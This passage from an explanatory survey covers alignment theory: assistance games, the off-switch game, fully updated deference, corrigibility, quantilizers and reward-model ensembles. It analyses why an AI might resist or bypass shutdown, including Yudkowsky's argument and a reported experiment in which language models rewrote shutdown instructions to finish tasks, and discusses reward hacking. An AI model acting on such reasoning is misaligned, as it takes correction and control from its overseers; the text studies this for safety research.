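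Finding the best pair of policies is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. The game then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. A game with 1,000 world states and 100 values of θ still has 100,000 hidden states. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger games than before, including a cooking task in which the human sometimes waits instead of picking an ingredient, because the robot learns more about the recipe that way.

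### Reading a written reward as evidence

The reward function a designer writes is also evidence about the true objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Alice tests it only on maps with grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't assign lava a sensible reward. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava.

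Inverse reward design treats the written function as a choice that made sense where the designer tested it:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The training maps had no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The robot should therefore consider both possible, even though Alice wrote only one of them. The same reasoning applies to some kinds of reward hacking. If two sensors always agreed in training, the robot can't know which one Alice cared about, so it should prefer a target where they still agree.

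A robot that is uncertain about its objective can still take risks. Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and a shortcut across it saves 2 points. Lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst of several plausible reward functions, and it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. This worked best when the robot had a direct indicator for each type of terrain or learned from raw sensor readings. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

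A robot that plans for the worst case will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. It would have to ask the designer whether something unfamiliar is gold or lava, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be essential. The method also works only if its hypotheses include something close to the true reward function. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values and could consider only weighted sums of them, probably none of its hypotheses would fit what Alice wants.

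### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a small assistance game in which the value of asking is easiest to calculate. A robot is considering an action. It can take the action at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A human who always judges correctly would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the human errs with probability e in either case, asking is worth

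0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is better than acting as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%.

Asking helps because the human's decision depends on whether the action is good. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of what it was doing, waiting would be worth only 0.5. A robot that assumes the off switch is pressed regardless of whether its action is good therefore has a reason to disable the switch.

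The more confident the robot is, the less human error it tolerates:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a perfect judge | Error rate below which asking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

At 99% confidence, a perfect judge can add at most 0.2, while a judge who errs 5% of the time would lose more than that by blocking good actions.

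Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, on the other hand, asking is optimal only when the human is perfectly rational. For beliefs that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking is

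σ² × S − |μ| × P

S is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and P is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. If the human judges perfectly and the robot's belief about the action's value has a mean of 1, the gain from deferring is 0.08 when the standard deviation is 1 and 0.40 when it is 2.

A constant error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people follow the Boltzmann rule and err less when more is at stake. A person with β = 0.1 would wrongly block the +10 action 27% of the time but wrongly allow the −20 one only 12% of the time. At 70% confidence, asking this person has an expected value of 4.4, much better than acting. At 99% confidence, asking has an expected value of 7.2, but acting is better. Sometimes we want a robot to act without deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues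 point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. In simulations, exaggerating its uncertainty strengthened its incentive to ask but made it less useful, because it was worse at choosing what to propose. This loss grew with the number of available actions.

### Fully updated deference

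In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the human's objective only by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute develops this into a general objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, written for the website Arbital.

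Suppose the human judge errs 10% of the time, so that asking has an expected value of 5.7. If the system could study people until it knew whether the action was good, it would act only in the good case, for an expected value of 7. Learning first and then acting alone is therefore better than deferring. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain, because it can't learn or act later if it is off.

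The objection assumes that the system believes people's behaviour is evidence about its objective, since otherwise it would have no reason to defer to them. It also assumes that the system can collect this evidence without their permission, and that it expects to pursue the objective better than they would once it has learned what it can. The result is dangerous only if the objective it arrives at is seriously wrong.

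Uncertainty that remains after learning doesn't restore deference. Suppose the system has narrowed the possibilities to two utility functions and no further observation can separate them:

| Outcome | First function (probability 0.6) | Second function (probability 0.4) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The system chooses C, as would a system with no uncertainty whose single utility function assigned the outcomes values of 6, 4 and 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved an equivalent result for assistance games: once the robot can no longer observe the human, its best policy is to maximise the reward for the average θ. Suppose C's true value is −20, under an objective to which the system assigns zero probability. People rush to switch the system off, but it assigns 0 to being off and 7 to C, and none of its hypotheses make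 C bad, so it continues with C if it can.

One possible fix is to make the system believe that it can't learn any more from people's behaviour. *Problem of fully updated deference* replies that this removes the reason to defer, because an attempt to switch the system off is also behaviour. People want the system to conclude that its reasoning will reach the wrong answer even after it has taken their objections into account. Nobody has a formal account of such beliefs, although the article mentions a puzzle in decision theory with a similar structure as a possible starting point.

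*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the papers on assistance games and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Russell replied that a system could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given the true objective zero probability, which they should never do. As long as the true objective has some probability, evidence can raise it. Russell also questioned whether the system could simply keep observing. If waiting might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources, the system would have to ask about that too.

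Yudkowsky answered that a system stops learning when it expects the drawbacks of gathering more evidence to outweigh the benefits, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that, at that point, the average objective under any learning rule that people can now write down will be far from what they value. He accepts that a correct rule would produce a system that is safe to leave in charge. But people still couldn't correct such a system, so if the designers had left out one line of code, it wouldn't let them add it.

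Both sides can agree that a system should stop deferring once its estimate is right, because correction could then only make things worse. They disagree about how likely the system is to stop deferring when its estimate is wrong. Keeping the right hypothesis in the prior is necessary but not sufficient, as earlier results show. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that watching people isn't enough to tell what they want from their mistakes, and Everitt and colleagues' Bayesian agent could fail when it had no way to cross-check corrupted rewards.

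Russell also argued that a small error is tolerable. If the system's objective differs from the true one by 0.1%, he reasoned, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value, probably far more than they could achieve alone. This is roughly correct if the error is small for every outcome. If values run from 0 to 1 and the objective is never off by more than 0.001, a system that maximises it falls at most 0.002 short of the best achievable value. The argument fails if the error is small only on average, as in the railway example from Cross and colleagues, where one wrong value among a million causes a crash. It therefore depends on how the learning rule distributes its errors, which nobody knows for rules that would apply to a whole society's values.

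### Mistakes in the system's model

A programming error can have the same effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game with a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the system scores the bad case at +54 instead of −50.

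With the sign error, the system estimates the value of the risky action as either 2 or 54. Both are higher than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says. In 5% of cases the action is bad and the sign is wrong, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if the human gives the best possible orders, the expected result is about −1.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system assigns no probability to cases in which stopping would be better. The command is informative only to a system that assigns some probability to being about to do harm. If the designers instead hard-code obedience to the command, the human can order the safe action and then shut the system down if it does something else. This yields a value of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

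Hard-coding also fails if the faulty system can avoid places where anyone can give the command. Carey considers two ways to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working system switch itself off. Giving the system whatever reward it would have received by continuing makes it indifferent, so it would avoid the button for any slight advantage, such as reusing the button's parts. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module that engineers can verify and that works even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions contains serious errors. The rest of the system would also need a reason not to remove it.

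In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examine the drawbacks of obedience. In their model, a human gives a series of orders, and the robot either always obeys or does what it infers the human would prefer. They prove that with a correct model, a robot that acts on its inferences does at least as well as one that always obeys. It does better if the human sometimes errs, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it ends up following only the orders that are actually best for the human.

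The advantage can disappear when the model is wrong. Suppose a thermostat's model only allows comfort to rise steadily or fall steadily with temperature. The model can explain a request for the hottest or coldest setting but not for one in the middle, so the thermostat never complies with a request for a middle setting. Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models omitted something the human cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were too obedient but still did better than if they had always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards models with more features.

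How a robot estimates preferences from orders also matters. A robot that ignores its prior and acts on the preferences that make the orders most probable will follow the first order whenever any robot that infers preferences from orders would. It also behaves the same if it misjudges how rational the human is. Since it should nearly always obey the first order, an early estimate that favors disobeying is a sign that its model is missing something, and the robot can respond by obeying. This check catches missing features, but Carey shows that a similar one can miss an error in how the robot represents its own actions. If the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, it can keep performing the bad one while predicting the human's orders perfectly.

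### When the system knows things the person doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes the human can see everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

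| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. The user's best policy is then to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The assistant does better if it runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. The user then knows which code the assistant has whenever it asks, and so always answers correctly, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Both are better off, even though the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time.

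Garber and colleagues prove that a system can always defer to the human without loss if the human knows everything the system knows. The system never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the system less information can make the system defer less. More communication can also reduce deference, even though it never reduces the expected reward. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an assistance-game agent will reliably shut down when it should, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

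These results are a problem for using assistance games as a safety measure. People most need an off switch when a system knows much more than they do, but under the theory, this is when the system has the least reason to leave the decision to them. This is harmless in the example because the system shares the user's objective exactly, but a system with a slightly wrong objective would have the same reasons to act without asking.

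### Incomplete preferences and strict priorities

A system that keeps only a single best estimate of what people want has even less reason to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a system that learns a person's utilities from their recorded preferences, and proves that if the person sometimes errs, the system will defer only if it represents its uncertainty about those utilities. A system that predicts only a value of +5 for an action can't gain from asking, and if the person would wrongly block the action 1% of the time, asking lowers the expected value by 0.05.

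Benavoli and colleagues extend this result to forced choices between incomparable options, which can make a person look irrational. In the example with values of +10 and −20, a judge who seems to answer at random has a 50% error rate, so asking is worth 0.5, less than acting. The system would then stop deferring to the person, even though they have made no mistake.

Their remedy is to let people say that they can't choose, and to learn several utility functions at once. In one of their examples, a person scores three options on two functions: 7.25 and 1.79 for the first option, 9.47 and 3.05 for the second, and 9.1 and 8.88 for the third. The system can reject the first option because the second is better on both functions, but it can't rank the second against the third because each is better on one. Both remain acceptable, and the system doesn't treat the person's hesitation as an error.

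For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues rely on lexical priority rather than uncertainty. The system compares options on obedience to the shutdown command first and considers the task only to break ties, so no finite task value can outweigh the command. If the system instead added the two values, with obedience worth 100 and finishing a task worth 1,000, it would finish the task. Raising the 100 would only move the problem to larger tasks. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean, because no number of small gains adds up to the larger one. Whether shutdown is desirable also has to depend on what the person has said, or the system would have a reason to cause shutdowns or prevent them.

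*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar design from an impossibility result. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. The paper considers environments in which an agent can either shut down or permanently replace its reward with a higher one. It proves that no single reward function, summed over time, makes an agent meet five standard criteria of corrigibility in all such environments. It therefore proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task.

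Strict priority answers the fully updated deference objection for shutdown, since the system obeys even when it is certain that it knows better. But designers still have to specify correctly in advance what counts as a command and as obeying it. Strict priority also behaves badly under uncertainty. If one plan has a one-in-a-billion higher chance of interfering with a future shutdown command than another, the system must reject it, however much more useful it is. A practical version would need someone to choose a threshold below which such risks don't count.

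### Can anyone build one?

Until recently, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a new algorithm, AssistanceZero. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) says that AssistanceZero performs well in experiments but has not been proven to learn to play optimally.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues supply the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee, for games that a human and an assistant play many times. In each round, the human sees what they currently want and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only that action. Learning is difficult because there are so many possible pairs of policies, about 30 billion if there are ten possible wants and the human and the assistant each have five actions. The algorithms eventually earn at least about 63% of what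 the best fixed pair would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in the class NP, which few complexity theorists believe. In the basic version, the average shortfall from this 63% shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the human and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, halving it takes four times as many.

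The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, which real users won't do. It also assumes that the assistant sees the true reward after every round. In practice, the assistant would get ratings that may be noisy, biased or open to influence, and learning from such ratings is the hardest part of value learning.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) avoid the heavy computation in games where a person can signal what they want without losing any reward. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. The next block has to go on the side for the first shape, but can go on the side or on top for the second. The robot initially gives the first shape a probability of 20%. The person then puts a block on the side.

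An ordinary learner assumes that people who want the second shape would put the block on the side half the time. It therefore raises the probability of the first shape only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%, and builds the second. Putting the block on top would not help either, so a person who wants the first shape has no way to get it, however rational the robot takes them to be. The robot can't be corrected, even though it is uncertain about the objective and updates correctly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead have the robot assume that the person chose the action to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would then have put the block on top, so the robot infers from a block on the side that the person wants the first shape.

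This works if the person knows the convention. Someone who wants the second shape but doesn't know the convention will put the block on the side half the time and get the wrong shape. If 80% of people want the second shape and nobody knows the convention, the new robot is wrong 40% of the time and the ordinary learner only 20%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this concern, and reply that their robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result. A person can learn the convention after one mistake, but nothing they learn will help with the ordinary learner. They tested the method only on this simple task.

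No widely used AI assistant appears to work by solving an assistance game. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe RLHF as the conventional approach and say that researchers largely consider assistance games too hard to compute. In these theorems, an AI defers only if it is uncertain about the objective, and RLHF usually discards that uncertainty. A chatbot may ask a clarifying question because training rewarded such questions, without calculating how much the answer would help.

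Uncertainty about a hidden human objective is also hard to build into neural networks in practice. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* notes that developers train these networks by rewarding good outputs, which leaves no obvious place to insert that uncertainty. Russell replied that future systems may combine neural networks with directly programmed parts, as game-playing systems such as AlphaZero already combine them with search. Inverse reinforcement learning has worked in narrower settings, such as learning aerobatic helicopter flight from a skilled pilot, where engineers had already reduced the problem to a few unknown numbers.

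Models trained in the usual way don't reliably defer. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models working through a series of tasks were warned that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction to finish the work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers normally intend to take precedence over user messages.

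## Optimising less where the objective is in doubt

Designers can also limit how hard a system pursues an objective that may be wrong. Unlike an off switch, this protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake in time, but a system limited this way will also miss some real improvements.

### Uncertainty is not caution

A system that is uncertain about its objective isn't necessarily cautious. The robot that took the shortcut across lava, for example, maximised an average over its hypotheses, which doesn't reflect how much they differ.

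Maximising the average over the system's hypotheses is the right choice if those hypotheses and their probabilities are right. The average already includes the bad outcomes, so a further penalty for doubt would count them twice. The argument for caution is that the probabilities may be wrong, or the true objective may not be among the hypotheses, and the system can't tell. Everitt and colleagues' Bayesian agent allowed for faulty sensors but still averaged over its hypotheses, and it could suffer nearly the worst possible regret in worlds about which its starting beliefs were wrong.

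### Quantilizers

The best-known rule for limiting optimisation is quantilization, which comes from Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer, which starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from the trusted distribution. When q = 1, it imitates that distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions that the distribution allows.

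Write p(a) for the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions in the top fraction have a total trusted probability of q, so choosing only among them multiplies each one's probability by 1/q. All other actions get zero. Now let h(a) be the harm that an action does beyond what the estimate captures, where h is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a) · h(a)

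The expected harm from a 10% quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and from a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. In the earlier example of a million plans, the evaluator's flaw affects one plan in 10,000, so a 1% quantilizer picks a flawed plan 1% of the time, while a maximiser always does. The quantilizer's average true value is about 2.6 whether or not the flaw favours bad plans. The maximiser gets −2.5 if the flaw favours bad plans and 2.5 if it doesn't.

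No other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher estimated value than a quantilizer. A rule that gave some action more than 1/q times its trusted probability would break the limit if all the harm lay in that action. The most a rule can safely do is give the highest-ranked actions exactly 1/q times their trusted probability until the probabilities add up to one, as a quantilizer does. *Another view of quantilizers* starts instead from the assumption that the estimate doesn't overstate true value by much on average across the trusted distribution. The same rule is then the best choice against the worst true objective that fits this assumption.

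An older idea is satisficing, which means accepting any action that is good enough. One objection is that building a powerful maximiser might itself be good enough. A quantilizer would probably avoid this, because people rarely build one and so the trusted distribution would give that action very little probability.

The KL penalty in RLHF also keeps a system close to trusted behaviour, but it limits the average logarithm of the change in probability, while a quantilizer limits how much any one answer's probability can rise. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, a policy raised the probability of one-in-a-billion answers to 1% with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A 1% quantilizer has a much larger KL divergence, 4.6 nats, but it can't make those answers more likely than one in ten million. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. It raises an answer's probability at most n-fold,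 because it can choose only from the n answers it draws.

Adding a bonus for human-like behaviour to the estimated value does not give this protection. *When to use quantilization* points out that a system that maximises the weighted sum of the two tends to settle on a single action. If that action is rare in the trusted distribution, it could do unlimited harm while adding little to the distribution's average harm.

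### How selective to be

A smaller q raises the estimated value but also the possible harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's result as a guarantee on true value. If the trusted distribution has an average hidden loss of at most k, and the hidden part of an action's value is never positive, then

true value ≥ average estimated value of the top fraction − k/q

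Suppose the estimated values of trusted actions are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and k is 0.05:

| Top fraction | Average estimated value | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 5 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 0.1% | 9.995 | 50 | −40 |

Going from 100% to 10% nearly doubles the guaranteed value. Going from 10% to 1% loses that whole gain, because the estimated value rises only a little while the possible loss grows tenfold. If the estimated values hardly differed, imitation would be best.

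The designer has to know k, or at least a limit on it, and evidence about rare disasters is hard to get. If 10,000 recorded human actions include no disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A 1% quantilizer could then cause a disaster up to about 3% of the time. If the trusted distribution leads to disaster 1% of the time, a 1% quantilizer gives no protection.

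Quantilizing also relies on the assumption that hidden value is never positive. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden value of +1,000 and half −1,000, so the distribution is harmless on average. A quantilizer that takes the top half by estimated value might keep only the harmful actions. MIRI describes this as a weakness in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. Carey proves that if hidden value can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, either maximising or imitating has a better guarantee than quantilizing. The method therefore suits tasks where going wrong is much easier than doing unexpectedly well, and where a modest improvement on human performance is enough.

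### Many choices in a row

The risk of harm also accumulates over repeated choices. Suppose a person making a certain kind of choice causes a disaster one time in 100,000. A 10% quantilizer may do so one time in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent choices, the person's risk of causing at least one disaster is about 10%, but the quantilizer's could be as high as 63%.

The increase can be much larger if the harm comes from a combination of choices. If a particular sequence of 20 actions would be disastrous, a system that quantilizes each action separately can multiply the probability of that sequence by up to 10²⁰, even if no single action looks unusual.

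A system can avoid this by quantilizing whole sequences, which restores the original limit of 10 times the expected harm. But it then gives up nearly all the benefit. Suppose the estimated values of the separate choices are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. Taking the top 10% each time raises the average estimated value by about 1.75 per choice. Taking the top 10% of whole sequences of 10,000 choices raises it by less than 0.02 per choice, because high and low values mostly cancel out over a long sequence.

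*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, where each action affects the next state. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time (the time grows only as a power of the problem's size), so computing a cautious policy need not be fundamentally harder than computing an optimal one. The designer still has to choose between a loose limit on harm and a small gain.

### Choosing at random among high rewards

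Everitt and colleagues use the same idea against corrupt rewards. Their agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Suppose a fraction f of the states is corrupt. In the easy environments they assume, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states passes the threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt state is at most f/(1 − δ). Otherwise the agent earns at least δ per step. This gives

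average true reward ≥ δ · (1 − f/(1 − δ))

The best threshold is 1 − √f, which limits the regret per step to at most 1 − (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this bound is about 0.06, whereas the Bayesian agents' regret could be close to 1. If 10% are corrupt, the bound is 0.53. In the earlier house with ten rooms, up to two of them corrupt, it is 0.69, compared with 0.9 for the Bayesian agents.

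Acting at random improves the guarantee because a random choice among many good readings will usually pick a true one, whichever ones are false. Randomising would add nothing if the faults were randomly placed. It also matters whether the agent randomises over actions or states. If 99 of 100 actions lead to one corrupt state and the other leads to a good state, an agent that picks actions at random reaches the corrupt state 99% of the time, while one that picks between the two states at random reaches the good state half the time.

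Everitt and colleagues tested their agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action by trial and error, and with a "softmax" version that picks actions partly at random. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs:

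| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizers did much better than Q-learning, but their results varied widely between runs because some agents, by chance, stayed on the corrupt tile. With one goal tile, all three thresholds admit the same two tiles, so by definition the three quantilizers should behave alike and earn about 0.45. Two of them earned far less, which suggests that the implementation differed from the definition.

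Most environments don't let a system earn high reward by staying in one place, so it has to choose among policies. Many high-scoring policies may lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the policies to earn their rewards in different states, but finding such policies takes too much data and computation to be practical.

Carey used three simulated tasks to test quantilizers that learn from human demonstrations. In one, a hopping robot received a proxy reward for leaning forward, while its true reward depended on staying up and moving forward. A reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. A quantilizer trained on the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations did substantially better than imitation. In the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball, the quantilizers beat the reinforcement learner but did somewhat worse than imitation.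 Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. Selecting only the top demonstrations also leaves fewer to learn from, since the top tenth of Carey's 380 pinball games is 38 games.

### Pessimism over several reward models

A developer who has no trusted distribution can still train several reward models and lower the score of any answer on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general formula for the lowered score:

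score = −b · log E[exp(−r/b)]

Here r is the reward from each model, E averages over the models, and a smaller b means more caution. The formula describes an adversary who tries to lower the answer's score by giving more weight to the models that reward it least, but each nat of KL divergence from equal weights adds b to the score.

Suppose eight of ten models give an answer a reward of 1 and two give it −1. At b = 1, the adversary raises the weight of the two dissenting models from 20% to 65%, which lowers the average to about −0.3. Adding the adversary's cost brings the score to 0.18. A common alternative subtracts a multiple of the variance, which here is 0.64, from the mean:

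| Caution | Formula | Mean − variance/(2b) |
|---|---|---|
| b very large | 0.6 (the mean) | 0.6 |
| b = 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| b = 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| b = 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.6 |
| b close to 0 | −1 (the minimum) | no lower limit |

If all ten models give another answer 0.5, a system that uses the mean will rank the disputed answer higher, while one with b = 1 will rank the agreed answer higher. Using the variance penalty gives exactly the same result as the formula if the possible rewards follow a normal distribution. With strong caution and model scores that fall into only two clusters, the penalty can push the final score below the lowest score any model gave.

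Hahami and colleagues also show that uncertainty can make a system bolder. One standard Bayesian treatment gives the same formula without the two minus signs, and at b = 1 it assigns the disputed answer a score of 0.81, which is above the mean. Whether doubt lowers or raises a score therefore depends on the designer's choice.

They suggest setting b equal to the weight of the KL penalty, so that developers have one fewer number to tune, though they acknowledge that the two have different roles. They report no experiments. The formula also depends on reward models whose disagreement reflects how wrong they are, and a small ensemble measures disagreement poorly. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%.

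### What ensembles have achieved

Early experiments were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) followed the design of Gao and colleagues and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then compared three ways of combining the models' scores, which were the mean, the minimum, and the mean with a variance penalty. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

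With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Taking the ensemble's minimum or penalising its variance showed no overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy, because one model that greatly overrates an answer can still raise the average. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A KL penalty alone had to be 20 times as large to eliminate it, which reduced performance considerably. Four or five models gave most of the benefit.

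These tests suited ensembles because the errors the experimenters added were random. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed on the outputs of an optimised policy. More than half the time, two reward models built on different language models chose different answers as the best of 16.

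In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to compare the selected summaries with those of the original policy. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. An ensemble built on one language model won 87.3%, and an ensemble built on five won 90%, about a third fewer losses than the single model. Using several language models therefore helped, but it required repeating the stage of training that takes the most compute.

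Even in the more diverse ensembles, the members shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for an assistant contained lists, but after reinforcement learning the share rose to roughly 50%. Summaries became twice as long and copied much more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of each ensemble rewarded these changes, so no penalty for disagreement could prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimisation takes the policy.

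*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that enlarging an ensemble of reward models reduces reward hacking if the models' shared estimate of reward is unbiased, but only reproduces the bias more exactly if it is biased. This is because, as the ensemble grows, policies trained on its average reward approach the policy that is best for that shared estimate. Collecting more labels from biased raters likewise reproduces their bias more exactly.

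Much of the later work aims to reduce the memory and compute that ensembles need, since five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model have 35 billion parameters to store and run. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) investigates a measure of uncertainty that developers can add to a single trained reward model. Hahami and colleagues list other approaches, including models that share everything but their final layer, models that predict a whole distribution of rewards, and a system that sends uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge. Reducing memory and compute makes it practical to run more models, but models that share most of their parameters are also likely to share more of their errors.

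Pessimism can also suppress good answers. Suppose five models score a routine answer with a true value of 1 and an original answer with a true value of 3. Their errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the routine answer and 2 on the original one. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the five scores averages about 0.77 for the routine answer and 0.67 for the original one, so choosing by the lowest score tends to favour the worse answer. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse overall than the other rules, and that the mean was at or near the top in most comparisons. Cautious rules did slightly better than the mean when smaller reward models judged summaries.

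### Pessimistic agents that ask for help

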